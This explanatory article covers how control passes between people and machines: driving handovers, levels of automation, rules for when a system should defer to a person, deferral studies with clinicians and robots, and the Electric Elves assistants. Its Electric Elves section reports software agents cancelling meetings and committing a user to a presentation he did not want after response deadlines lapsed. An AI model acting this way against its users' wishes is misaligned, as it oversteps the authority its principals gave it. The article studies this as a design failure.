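# Transferring control between humans and machines: override, handover and the timing of requests for help

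## What it means to transfer control between a person and a machine

A transfer of control is a change in whether a person or a machine is performing a task or making a decision. Transfers happen wherever a machine does most of the work and a person is still responsible for some of it, as in cars, aircraft, hospitals, weapons systems and, more recently, software agents. Designers have to decide when the machine should ask for help, how the person takes over, and which one prevails if they disagree. Most of the research comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems.

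One example is Drive Pilot, which Mercedes-Benz introduced in 2023. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, reports that American drivers could use it only on certain highway sections in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. Within these operating limits, known in driving as the "operational design domain", the car drives and the driver may look away. According to Auto.cz's *Samočinně po městě už letos, slibuje Mercedes-Benz. Zatím však jen v Německu* (2026), the driver of a car of this type may read but not sleep, because the car may require the driver to take over within a few seconds.

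Suppose it starts to rain and the car issues a takeover request, a signal that the driver must take control. The time budget is the time between that signal and the moment the car can no longer cope. The takeover time is the time from the signal to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. If the takeover time exceeds the time budget, safety depends on the fallback, which is whatever the car does to reach a safe state when nobody takes over. This kind of transfer, started by the machine and passing control to a person, is called a handover.

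*A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving* (Lu and de Winter, 2015) sorts transfers into four cases, by whether the driver or the automation starts the transfer and which of them has control afterwards.

| Case | Who starts it | Who has control afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine asks the person (handover) | Machine | Person | The car reaches its operating limits and signals to the driver |
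| The person overrides the machine | Person | Person | The driver brakes because the car has missed an obstacle |
| The machine takes over from the person | Machine | Machine | The car takes control when its driver has a heart attack |
| Control returns to the machine | Usually the person | Machine | The driver switches the system back on |

A person overrides a machine by stopping, replacing or reversing what it is doing or has decided. An override has an advantage over a handover because the person who starts it is the one who will take control, and has usually prepared to do so. In a handover, the machine determines when the driver receives control. Lu and de Winter warn that a driver who cannot respond properly may have a serious accident, and they suggest that this is why most simulator experiments have studied handovers.

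The return of control to the machine gets less attention, partly because the driver has been driving and knows the situation. It can still go wrong if the driver is mistaken about whether the machine has taken control. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) includes the return in its definition of an intervention. For example, a driver might halt automatic parking while a group of children passes. The machine resumes after a set time or event, and the driver should be able to see that it has.

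It is less settled whether a brief intervention counts as a transfer of control. Automatic emergency braking lasts a second or two and then leaves the driver in charge. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) excludes such interventions from driving automation because they do not change the driver's role. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, count the same braking as a machine taking control from a human. The second reading is more useful for questions of authority, meaning the right to have the last word when person and machine disagree, because the driver lacks that right during the braking.

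### Trading, sharing and the levels of automation

In all four cases, one party acts at a time. This is called trading control, and Drive Pilot is an example. In sharing control, the person and machine work on the same task at once, as when a lane-keeping system adds a gentle turning force to the steering wheel while the driver steers. The distinction goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people operate underwater vehicles remotely.

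Writers define shared control differently. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, includes cases where the two parties split a task, with the driver steering and the computer managing speed. De Winter and colleagues would treat steering and speed as separate tasks and say that the driver has traded control of speed to the computer. In their article, they debate among themselves whether sharing or trading suits driving better. Those who favor sharing argue that drivers who always keep their hands on the wheel are better placed to catch the machine's errors, and that no sudden handover is needed. Those who favor trading argue that it is the more promising way to make roads safer. They eventually agree that sharing works better in environments of medium complexity and trading in simple ones, but note that few experiments have compared the two directly.

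Sheridan and Verplank also proposed a scale of levels of automation, which later authors have copied so often that it serves as a common vocabulary. In the simplified form that Inagaki gives, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of possible actions.
3. The computer narrows the set to a few.
4. The computer suggests one action.
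5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

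The important step is from level 5, the last level at which the machine needs the person's agreement to act, to level 6, where it acts unless the person objects. At level 6 the machine therefore goes ahead even when the person is silent because they are distracted, overloaded or unconscious.

Two aircraft systems from Inagaki illustrate the difference. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners, is at level 4. It tells pilots to climb or descend. Pilots are expected to start within five seconds, but they may disregard the instruction if they are sure it is wrong. A ground-collision system for combat aircraft is at level 6. It warns the pilot to pull up, and if the pilot does not respond, the computer takes control and flies the manoeuvre. Whether a machine should ever have that power is a long-running dispute. At level 6, the machine carries on if nobody vetoes its action, whereas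 an unanswered takeover request may leave the vehicle with nobody in control if the system simply switches off when the time is up.

The scale has limits that people tend to overlook because it is popular. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, point out that the original title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step". Calling a whole aircraft "level 6" goes well beyond that restriction. They also note that the original description of level 6 has the computer inform the human in time to stop it, but the accompanying list of functions doesn't include a stop, which is a large omission for anyone designing an override.

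A later refinement, which Inagaki credits to Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, rates a machine separately on gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A committee of the US National Research Council used this approach for air traffic control. The committee favoured high automation for gathering and analysing information but wanted human controllers to keep making most decisions.

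The standards body SAE International has a separate scale for driving, whose numbers do not correspond to Sheridan and Verplank's. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. At level 3, the car does all the driving within its operating limits, and the driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request. At level 4, the car also performs its own fallback, so nobody has to respond within those limits. In terms of the four cases, level 2 depends on overrides, because the driver has to notice trouble without being told, and level 3 depends on handovers.

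Drive Pilot is a level 3 system, and carmakers are retreating from that level. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW is discontinuing its version in this year's 7 Series update and Mercedes-Benz is likely to drop Drive Pilot from two models, while both push more capable level 2 systems. S&P Global attributes this to high cost, low usefulness, weak demand and slow regulation, with liability as a background factor because the manufacturer is liable at level 3. FleetPoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* adds the "handover problem", which is that the car has to keep driving safely for several seconds, in conditions it may not handle well, while the driver gets ready. Because there are so many commercial reasons for the retreat, it is weak evidence on whether handovers can work.

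### From "who does what" to "who does what and when"

A driver's readiness depends largely on situation awareness. De Winter and colleagues, following the psychologist Mica Endsley, describe this as perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. A driver with good situation awareness sees that the front wheel of a parked car is turned, understands that the car may pull out, and expects to have to brake. A driver looking up from a book has not yet done any of this. They distinguish situation awareness from mode awareness, which is knowing what the automation is currently set to do. A driver who sees the road clearly may still fail to act if he or she wrongly believes the car is still steering. Although automation can reduce situation awareness, motivated drivers sometimes notice more when the car handles the controls, probably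 because they have attention to spare.

Early thinking about automation largely ignored such changes in readiness. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) describes how a National Research Council committee compared the strengths of people and machines in 1951, while preparing for a national air traffic control system. The comparison became known as the Fitts list, after its editor, Paul Fitts. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines were better at fast and precise responses, repetitive work, deductive reasoning and doing many things at once. The obvious way to use the list is to give each task to whichever is better at it.

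One objection is that the list is too general. Sheridan argued that applying it requires data about the particular context, and that such data mostly do not exist. The list also compared people with the machines of the 1950s, so some of its entries were bound to become outdated.

Inagaki's more basic objection is that a fixed division of tasks doesn't allow for changes in people or circumstances. An operator who outperforms the machine in the morning may not do so after long hours or under time pressure.

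Inagaki uses the airliner cockpit as an example. Pilots usually handle both horizontal and vertical navigation at takeoff. During the climb they may leave vertical navigation to the automation, and in cruise they often leave both to it. On the descent they may take either one back. A designer who had to assign each function permanently would have only four options (automate neither, one, the other, or both), and none would be practical. Inagaki therefore says that designers must decide "who does what and when".

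The idea of moving tasks back and forth between a person and a machine emerged from a US Air Force project at the University of Illinois in 1974. Researchers trying to put artificial intelligence into cockpits found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. William Rouse, who worked on the problem, later recalled asking why a task that either could do acceptably should belong to only one of them. The approach that followed, adaptive automation, shifts tasks according to events, the person's measured workload or a model of the person's performance. It makes better use of both the person and the machine but requires many more transfers, each of which can fail.

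### The ironies of automation

A person who takes over also needs the skill to do the job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial process plants, Bainbridge argued that automation tends to remove that skill while making it more important. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the rare and difficult tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

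An experienced operator can move a process from one steady output to another smoothly, with only a few actions. An inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may now control it like a beginner. Diagnosing faults poses a similar problem, because people retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often, and build it up only by acting and seeing the results. Operators usually have to step in after something has gone wrong, when they need more skill and less workload than average, but they are likely to have less skill and more workload.

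Bainbridge adds that operators who take over don't know the current state of the process. In manually controlled plants, they might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone responding to an alarm has to act before developing that understanding. Continuous monitoring doesn't solve the problem, because even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Also, if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is hard to see how the operator can judge whether those decisions are right.

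The argument's claim about vigilance has good support, and Cummings gives a similar limit of 20 to 30 minutes. The claim about lost skill is plausible but has less direct evidence than its fame suggests. De Winter and colleagues found few experiments on it in automated work, since a proper test would require one group of operators to use the automation for a long period and another to go without. Older laboratory studies, in which people returned to a task after a long break, suggest that people retain skills like steering fairly well, though they perform worse at first, and that they forget step-by-step procedures more readily. That initial dip matters a good deal in a handover, because the person may have only a few seconds to act.

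Bainbridge recommended regular periods of manual control, or simulator practice where that is impossible, rather than an end to automation. She observed that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training because people rarely have to intervene in them.

### What every protocol has to settle

Any protocol for transferring control has to specify who may start a transfer. Leaving that decision to the person respects human authority, but a person in difficulty may have no attention left to call for help. The experiments that Inagaki reviews had mixed results. In one, people managed their tasks more efficiently when they decided when to use the automation. In others, leaving the choice to people worked less well when workload changed abruptly, and tired participants were less likely to switch the automation on.

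The protocol also needs a signal that the other party will notice and understand, so a dashboard light is not enough for a driver who is reading a book. It needs a deadline that allows time to regain situation awareness as well as to move the hands. Estimates of this time from driving simulators range from several seconds to most of a minute, depending on what the researchers measured. Finally, the protocol needs a way to confirm to both sides that the transfer is complete. A hand on the wheel might mean that the driver is steering, or only that the driver has put down the book. If the car misclassifies this contact, the driver and the car may both be steering, or neither may be.

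Finally, the protocol has to specify what happens if the transfer fails. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommended doing it automatically. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, so someone or something has to keep it stable. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she considered a reliable automatic response necessary whatever the investment. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

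## How a machine decides whether to ask for a human

A machine that may be wrong can carry on or ask a person for help. Carrying on risks a mistake by the machine, while asking risks a mistake by the person and takes up some of their time and attention. The machine should therefore ask when the expected loss from its own error is greater than the expected loss from the person's error plus the loss from interrupting them. The expected loss from an error is the probability of the error multiplied by the loss it would cause.

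Let $p_M$ be the probability that the machine gets the case wrong, $p_H$ the probability that the person does, $L$ the cost of an error and $c$ the cost of asking. The machine should ask when

$$p_M L > p_H L + c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p_M > p_H + c/L.$$

Suppose an error causes a loss of 1,000, asking causes a loss of 20, and the person errs in 1% of cases. The average loss from asking is then 0.01 × 1,000 + 20 = 30. Carrying on has a higher average loss than this when the machine's error probability is above 3%, so the machine should ask above that threshold. If an error caused a loss of only 100, the threshold would rise to 21%, because the loss from interrupting the person would be large compared with the harm it might prevent. If an error still caused a loss of 1,000 but the person erred in 10% of cases, the threshold would be 12%.

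Asking a human means waiting for an answer, and on a motorway that delay may be the main drawback of asking. The formula also treats all errors as equally bad, but in cancer screening a designer would weight a missed tumour much more heavily than a false alarm. Even when the stakes are high, the machine need not ask about every case. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* describes "rule-out" screening, in which the machine clears only the mammograms with extremely low risk and radiologists read the rest. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, so even a very strict threshold could spare radiologists some of their reading.

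Errors in estimating $p_M$ have unequal consequences. In the example, a needless request wastes at most 30, while failing to make a needed one can waste up to 970. A machine that estimates its error probability at 1% when it is really 10% will carry on with an expected loss of 100, although asking for help would have limited the loss to 30.

### Chow's rule

The oldest well-known version of this reasoning comes from pattern recognition, where a program sorts inputs into classes. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) sets out the best rule for a program that may reject an input instead of classifying it. The program finds the answer with the lowest expected loss, then rejects the input if that loss is higher than a fixed loss for rejecting. With the numbers above, the fixed loss would be 30.

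*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a case with two classes. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for a rejection, the program should answer "positive" when the probability of that class is above 80%, answer "negative" when it is below 20%, and reject anything in between. The answer is the same whether the probability is 88% or 96%. A machine that follows Chow's rule therefore needs accurate probabilities only near its thresholds, which is much easier to achieve than accuracy everywhere.

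It can be hard to decide how much loss to assign to a rejection, for instance when the harm from a wrong diagnosis and a specialist's time are measured in different units. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) analyses two alternatives. A designer can cap the average loss on the cases the machine answers and let it answer as many as possible within that limit. Or the designer can fix the share of cases the machine must answer and minimise its average loss on those, which would suit a clinic whose specialists have time for one scan in ten. Franc and colleagues prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule, in which the machine answers cases whose expected loss is below a cutoff and rejects those above it. A designer who starts from a workload therefore still assigns a loss to rejections, perhaps without realising it.

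The proof assumes that the machine's probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the probability estimates are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on remote-sensing images. Separate thresholds make sense if a program is, say, more overconfident about forests than about lakes, but someone must first discover that difference.

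### Doing nothing, asking or acting

Chow's program can only answer or reject each input. A machine that offers a service can also leave the person alone. Horvitz studied this choice in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) with LookOut, a Microsoft program that he first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. LookOut read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment without asking.

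Horvitz assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each combination of what the system does and what the user wants. If $p$ is the probability that the user wants the service, then

$$\text{value of acting} = p \cdot u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p) \cdot u(\text{act, unwanted}),$$

and the value of doing nothing has the same form. Each is a straight line when plotted against $p$. The lines cross at a threshold that Horvitz calls $p^*$, and the system should act only above it. Asking adds a third line, and usually replaces the single threshold with two. The following values are made up to show how this works.

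| | User wants the service | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Acting is worth $p$, doing nothing is worth $1 - 0.5p$, and asking is worth 0.8 whatever the user wants. The system should do nothing when $p$ is below 40%, ask between 40% and 80%, and act above 80%. Without the option to ask, it should do nothing below 67% and act above it. A busy user dislikes questions more, which lowers the value of asking and narrows the range in which the system should ask from both ends. If that value fell below 0.67, the system should never ask, however unsure it was.

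LookOut could also avoid some questions by doing only part of a task. If it could not work out the time of a meeting from the email, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the user to finish.

In Horvitz's work, the machine is uncertain about what the user wants, and users are usually right about that. A language-model agent is in a similar position when it asks the user which of two files to delete. But a person asked whether a shadow on an X-ray is pneumonia may well be wrong, so $p_H$ matters again.

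### Deferring to a particular person

Chow's rule penalizes every rejection equally. When a rejected case goes to a person, this is reasonable only if the person is equally reliable on all cases. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) show that the usual method of training a model to reject is a special case of what they call learning to defer, in which the machine can pass a decision to a person instead of making it. The two are equivalent if the person's expected loss is the same for every case. Otherwise the machine should take account of which cases the person handles well or badly.

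One example from the research literature is a model that detects skin cancer but is inaccurate on melanomas without pigment. If the decision to ask for help depends only on the model's confidence, these cases go to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

An invented example shows how much damage this can do. The penalties are still 1,000 for an error and 20 for asking, and there are two equally common types of case.

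| | Machine's error rate | Person's error rate | Average cost if the machine decides | Average cost if it asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 12% | 15% | 120 | 170 |
| Type B | 6% | 1% | 60 | 30 |

Across both types the person errs in 8% of cases, so asking costs 100 on average. A machine that treats this as a fixed cost will ask when its own error probability is above 10%. It will therefore send the person type A and keep type B, at an average cost of 115 per case. This is worse than never asking, which would cost 90, or always asking, which would cost 100. A machine that compared itself with the person on each type would do the reverse and ask only about type B, at a cost of 75. In this example the machine estimates its own accuracy perfectly. It fails because it ignores how the person's accuracy differs between types, and this failure is likely wherever the same thing, such as a blurred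 image, makes a case hard for both the machine and the person.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the optimal rule when the aim is to make as few errors as possible. The machine should defer when

$$\max_y P(Y = y \mid x) \le P(M = Y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the case, $Y$ the right answer and $M$ the expert's answer. The left side is the machine's chance of being right with its best answer, and the right side is the expert's chance of being right on the same case. They also allow for a cost of asking. Adding it gives the basic rule again, except that both error probabilities now belong to the particular case.

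A system can decide when to defer by comparing two separately trained models, one that does the task and one that predicts when the expert will be right. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the first model is too simple to do the whole task. They illustrate this with data from two groups, where the expert is perfect on the larger one. A model that can only separate classes with a straight line, trained on both groups, fits neither. If it were trained together with the deferral rule, it could leave the larger group to the expert and do well on the smaller one.

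One solution adds "defer" to the classes the model can choose from. Training rewards the model for choosing the correct class, and also for choosing "defer" on examples that the expert got right. This requires a record of the expert's decisions on cases where the right answer is known.

Records of real human decisions are scarce. Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers because real data were hard to obtain, and Mozannar and Sontag used synthetic experts for their chest X-ray tests. The evidence of practical benefit therefore depends on simulated decisions, although the mathematics does not. Madras and colleagues made one of their simulated decision-makers strongly biased to test whether deferral could affect fairness as well as accuracy. They argue that if a doctor is biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should defer to that doctor less often on that group.

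Later work no longer assumes a single expert with fixed abilities. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) divides human labels for a set of small photographs into three groups, treats each group as an expert, and counts each consultation as one-twentieth of an error. Its method sends images to the more suitable experts rather than spreading them evenly, and is more accurate than the baseline. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises existing methods for treating people as "static oracles", and models how their performance declines with workload. If people do tire in this way, each request makes the next answer slightly less reliable, so the threshold for asking should rise over a shift.

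### What the machine can measure

The simplest signal a machine can use to estimate $p_M$ is that it has reached its operating limits. A car can check limits like Drive Pilot's, such as daylight and speed, fairly directly. A robot can also have limits on its own progress. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot that alerted its supervisor if it moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or covered no new ground for 10 seconds. Limits like these are easy to inspect and explain, but they don't cover difficulties that the designer did not foresee or the sensors do not register, such as faded lane markings on a sunny day.

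Engineers can also train several models separately and have the machine ask for help when their answers differ. *International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer* proposes that a model and a human examiner each assess a scan, with an expert deciding the case if they disagree. However, models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so they may agree on a wrong answer. Models may also disagree when nothing is wrong. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, point out that there are several good ways to grasp a cup, so a robot whose proposed movements vary widely is not necessarily about to drop it.

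A machine can also measure how much an input differs from its training data. If a car has never encountered snow, snow is a reason to ask for help, even when the car's confidence is high. But these methods detect unusual inputs, which only partly overlap with difficult ones. For example, a lorry painted in an odd pattern is unfamiliar but easy to avoid, while a melanoma without pigment can be hard to recognise because it may look much like harmless skin that the model has seen thousands of times.

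Many machines also produce probabilities for their answers. A machine is calibrated if these match the facts, so that it is wrong about 3% of the time when it reports a 3% chance of error. Because many models are not calibrated, engineers sometimes use conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single answer with a set of plausible ones. It works roughly as follows:

1. Engineers collect cases with known right answers from the setting where the machine will work.
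2. For each case, they record the probability that the machine gave to the right answer.
3. They find the level that 90% of these probabilities reach, with a small correction for the number of cases. Suppose it is 0.25.
4. In use, the machine keeps every answer to which it gives a probability of at least 0.25.

The resulting set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time, provided that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. This holds even if the machine's probabilities are poor, although the sets are then larger. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch the bowl, and the robot assigns a probability of 0.48 to a metal bowl, 0.41 to a plastic bowl and 0.06 to a plate. Both bowls stay in the set, so the robot asks which one the person meant.

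Ren and colleagues introduced this way of asking in 2023 with a robot planning system called KnowNo. According to Yuan and colleagues, KnowNo assumed the robot could carry out any plan it chose. Their system adds a "none of the above" option. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, compares the predicted results of several possible movements with the instruction. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to step in and correct its movements, which takes much more effort than answering a question. A robot's later choices depend on its earlier ones, so Yuan and colleagues calibrate on whole tasks, using the lowest probability the model gave to any correct option in each task. They report a 30% improvement on ambiguous tasks over earlier methods without calibration.

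The way a machine produces its probabilities also affects how well it chooses when to ask. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) compares several ways for a robot to choose when to confirm which object a person means. For every number of questions allowed, its two versions of conformal prediction did better than both KnowNo and a model that stated its confidence in words. The confirmations were simulated, so the comparison doesn't measure how well people answer the questions.

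The 90% guarantee is only an average, so the set might contain the right answer in nearly all easy cases but only half of the hard ones. It also ignores the stakes. A robot will ask a pointless question when choosing between two identical cups, but it will not ask for help when its set contains a single wrong answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) similarly criticizes research on the method for putting this kind of guarantee ahead of properties that people may care about more, such as making fewer harmful decisions.

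Confident error is the most serious problem because it can defeat all of these signals at once. The machine is within its limits, its models agree, the input looks familiar and only one answer seems plausible, but that answer is wrong. Yuan and colleagues found that an uncalibrated vision-language model may choose one of several faulty movements when it should reject them all. The machine then sends no request, and the remaining protection is a person who notices the problem unprompted. Designers can estimate how often this happens only by checking some of the cases in which the machine did not ask for help. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots that handle objects, lists intervention triggered by uncertainty among the areas that are still immature.

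### How people respond when a machine defers

Researchers usually test deferral by simulating it. They collect answers to the same cases from the machine and from people, then calculate how well the team would have done if the machine had deferred some of those cases to people. This assumes that people handle a deferred case the same way they would if there were no machine.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, drawn from a pool of 45 real cases. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient could have any combination of them. Clinicians assessed the first three cases alone. For the other six, one group saw all of a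 model's predictions. The other group saw any correct predictions, and a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong ones.

The researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, so that about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. A real system would not know the diagnoses and would do worse. The clinicians made the final decision in every case, so the model deferred by withholding advice rather than by handing over a decision. The results below are for diagnoses where the model's advice was potentially harmful.

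| | Clinician alone | All predictions shown | Potentially harmful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments (false positive rate) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments (false negative rate) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding bad advice brought unneeded treatment back to about its usual level, but missed treatments stayed as high as with the bad advice. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the overall gap between 62% and 55% was not. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had ticked a box to confirm that it did not mean this. Or the predictions they did see may have drawn their attention to the other conditions.

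Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and contained more physicians. Tiredness might explain part of the difference from the baseline, because the cases without AI always came first. A survey also puts less pressure on clinicians than a ward does. Still, the study is a good reason to base $p_H$ on people's error rate after the machine has deferred to them, rather than on their unaided performance. Jabbour and colleagues note that missing a treatment may do more harm in respiratory failure than giving an unneeded one, so using the unaided figure there could make deferral look safer than it is.

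Jiang and colleagues had the machine estimate how useful a person's help would be. Their robot explores on its own, but a remote supervisor can redirect it by placing points on a map. They trained the system that alerts the supervisor on 134 simulated missions to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make if a person stepped in. In training, an alert earned 6 to 11 points if the person's help led to progress and lost one point if it did not, so interrupting the person was treated as a minor drawback.

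Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors. Each did three ten-minute missions in random order: one without alerts, one with alerts based on the fixed limits on progress described above, and one with the learned alerts. Throughout, they also had to check whether the robot had labelled objects correctly, which divided their attention.

| | No alerts | Fixed limits | Learned alerts |
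|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per mission | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned system explored more with fewer interruptions, and participants reported less workload. They did not trust it more or rate its alerts as more useful. The difference in the robot's recovery time after an alert, 11 seconds against 14, was not statistically significant.

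The model predicted that people's average helpfulness would be 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the measured value was 0.65. However, the earlier simulations had assumed that people would answer at once, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that real users may delay or ignore an alert. After more than a third of the learned alerts, either nobody helped or the help was not followed by progress. "Helpfulness" here means progress after the person stepped in, some of which the robot might have made anyway. To check this, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 moments in simulation with and without help, and help added about 7.7 m² of explored area. They made no such comparison with the physical robot, so it is unclear how much of the progress after each real alert was due to the person.

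## When to ask, how long to wait and how many requests people can answer

Comparing expected losses shows whether a person's help is worth having, but the basic comparison treats the loss from asking as fixed and assumes that somebody answers. People are often away, asleep or busy with another machine, and the loss from delay usually grows while the machine waits. A machine that asks once and then waits indefinitely has no way to limit that loss if nobody answers.

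### What went wrong in the Electric Elves

Researchers at the University of Southern California ran into this problem with Electric Elves, software assistants that they built for their own research group. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) explains that each member of the group had an assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a presentation. Its most common and hardest decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user normally knew the answer, but Friday had to estimate it from clues such as the user's location. If Friday waited too long for the user to reply, everyone else was left in the meeting room without knowing whether the user was coming.

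The first version learned from examples. Friday recorded about a dozen features of each situation, what the user wanted done, and whether the user would let Friday make such decisions alone in future. From these records it learned one set of rules for what to do and another for when to ask. When the rules said to ask, Friday waited for as long as the user took, and colleagues wasted their time. The researchers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted on its own. This helped, but once the system was running around the clock it produced some serious failures:

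- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Another wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation that he did not want to give, again after the time limit expired.

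The time limit had a basic flaw. Friday asked the user about the decisions it was bad at, but when the user was slow to reply, the limit forced it to make them anyway.

### Planning beyond the first request

Scerri and colleagues replaced a single request for help with a "transfer-of-control strategy", a sequence of steps the machine plans in advance and follows until someone makes the decision. Some steps give the decision to a particular person or machine, usually for a limited time. Others allow more time by changing the arrangements that make delay harmful, for instance by postponing a meeting.

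In this notation, H stands for the human, A for the agent (the machine) and D for a step that gains time. H(5)A means that the machine asks the human, waits up to five minutes and then decides for itself, as the second version of Friday did. H(5)DH(10)A adds a postponement and a second wait of up to ten minutes. If a colleague could also make the decision, the machine could ask the colleague before deciding for itself.

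To compare strategies, a designer needs to estimate how good each party's decision would be, how soon each is likely to answer, how the cost of delay grows, and what it costs to buy time. Let $p(t)$ be the probability density of a decision arriving at time $t$, $Q(t)$ the expected quality of a decision made then by whoever is in control, and $W(t)$ the total cost of having waited until then. The expected utility of a strategy is

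$$EU = \int_0^\infty p(t)\,[Q(t) - W(t)]\,dt.$$

In words, the designer takes the value of a decision at each moment, weights it by the chance that the decision comes at that moment, and adds up the results. For a strategy that asks a human and takes the decision back at time $T$, this becomes

$$EU = \int_0^T p_H(t)\,[Q_H(t) - W(t)]\,dt + \left(1 - \int_0^T p_H(t)\,dt\right)[Q_A(T) - W(T)].$$

The first term covers the cases in which the human answers in time, and the second covers those in which the machine has to act alone. If the machine never takes the decision back, there is no second term, and the losses from delay keep growing until the human answers or there is no value left to lose.

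### How long to wait

Suppose answers arrive at random, on average after 5 minutes, so a machine that is still waiting has about a 0.2 chance of getting an answer in each minute. The person's decision is worth 30 more than the machine's. Delay loses little value at first and more later, at a rate of $t$ per minute at minute $t$.

Each extra minute of waiting has an expected gain of 0.2 × 30 = 6. The machine should keep waiting while the loss from delay is less than 6 per minute, and stop at 6 minutes, when $0.2 \times 30 = t$. The probability that an answer has come by then is $1 - e^{-0.2 \times 6}$, or 70%. The table compares this time limit with others, with the value of acting alone immediately set to zero.

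| Time limit | Chance of an answer | Average gain from answers | Average cost of delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not ask | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 minutes | 45% | 13.5 | 3.0 | 10.5 |
| 6 minutes | 70% | 21.0 | 8.4 | 12.5 |
| 12 minutes | 91% | 27.3 | 17.3 | 10.0 |
| No limit | 100% | 30.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 |

The exact time limit on waiting matters little here. Any limit from four to eight minutes gives at least 93% of the best value, but waiting without a limit loses more than half of it.

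The best limit depends heavily on how quickly people answer, so a single five-minute limit could not suit all of Friday's requests. Its users took about five minutes on average to reply to a message on their workstation, an hour to reply to one on a handheld computer, and two days when the question was whether to give a presentation. If the average is an hour and everything else is as before, the machine should stop waiting after half a minute.

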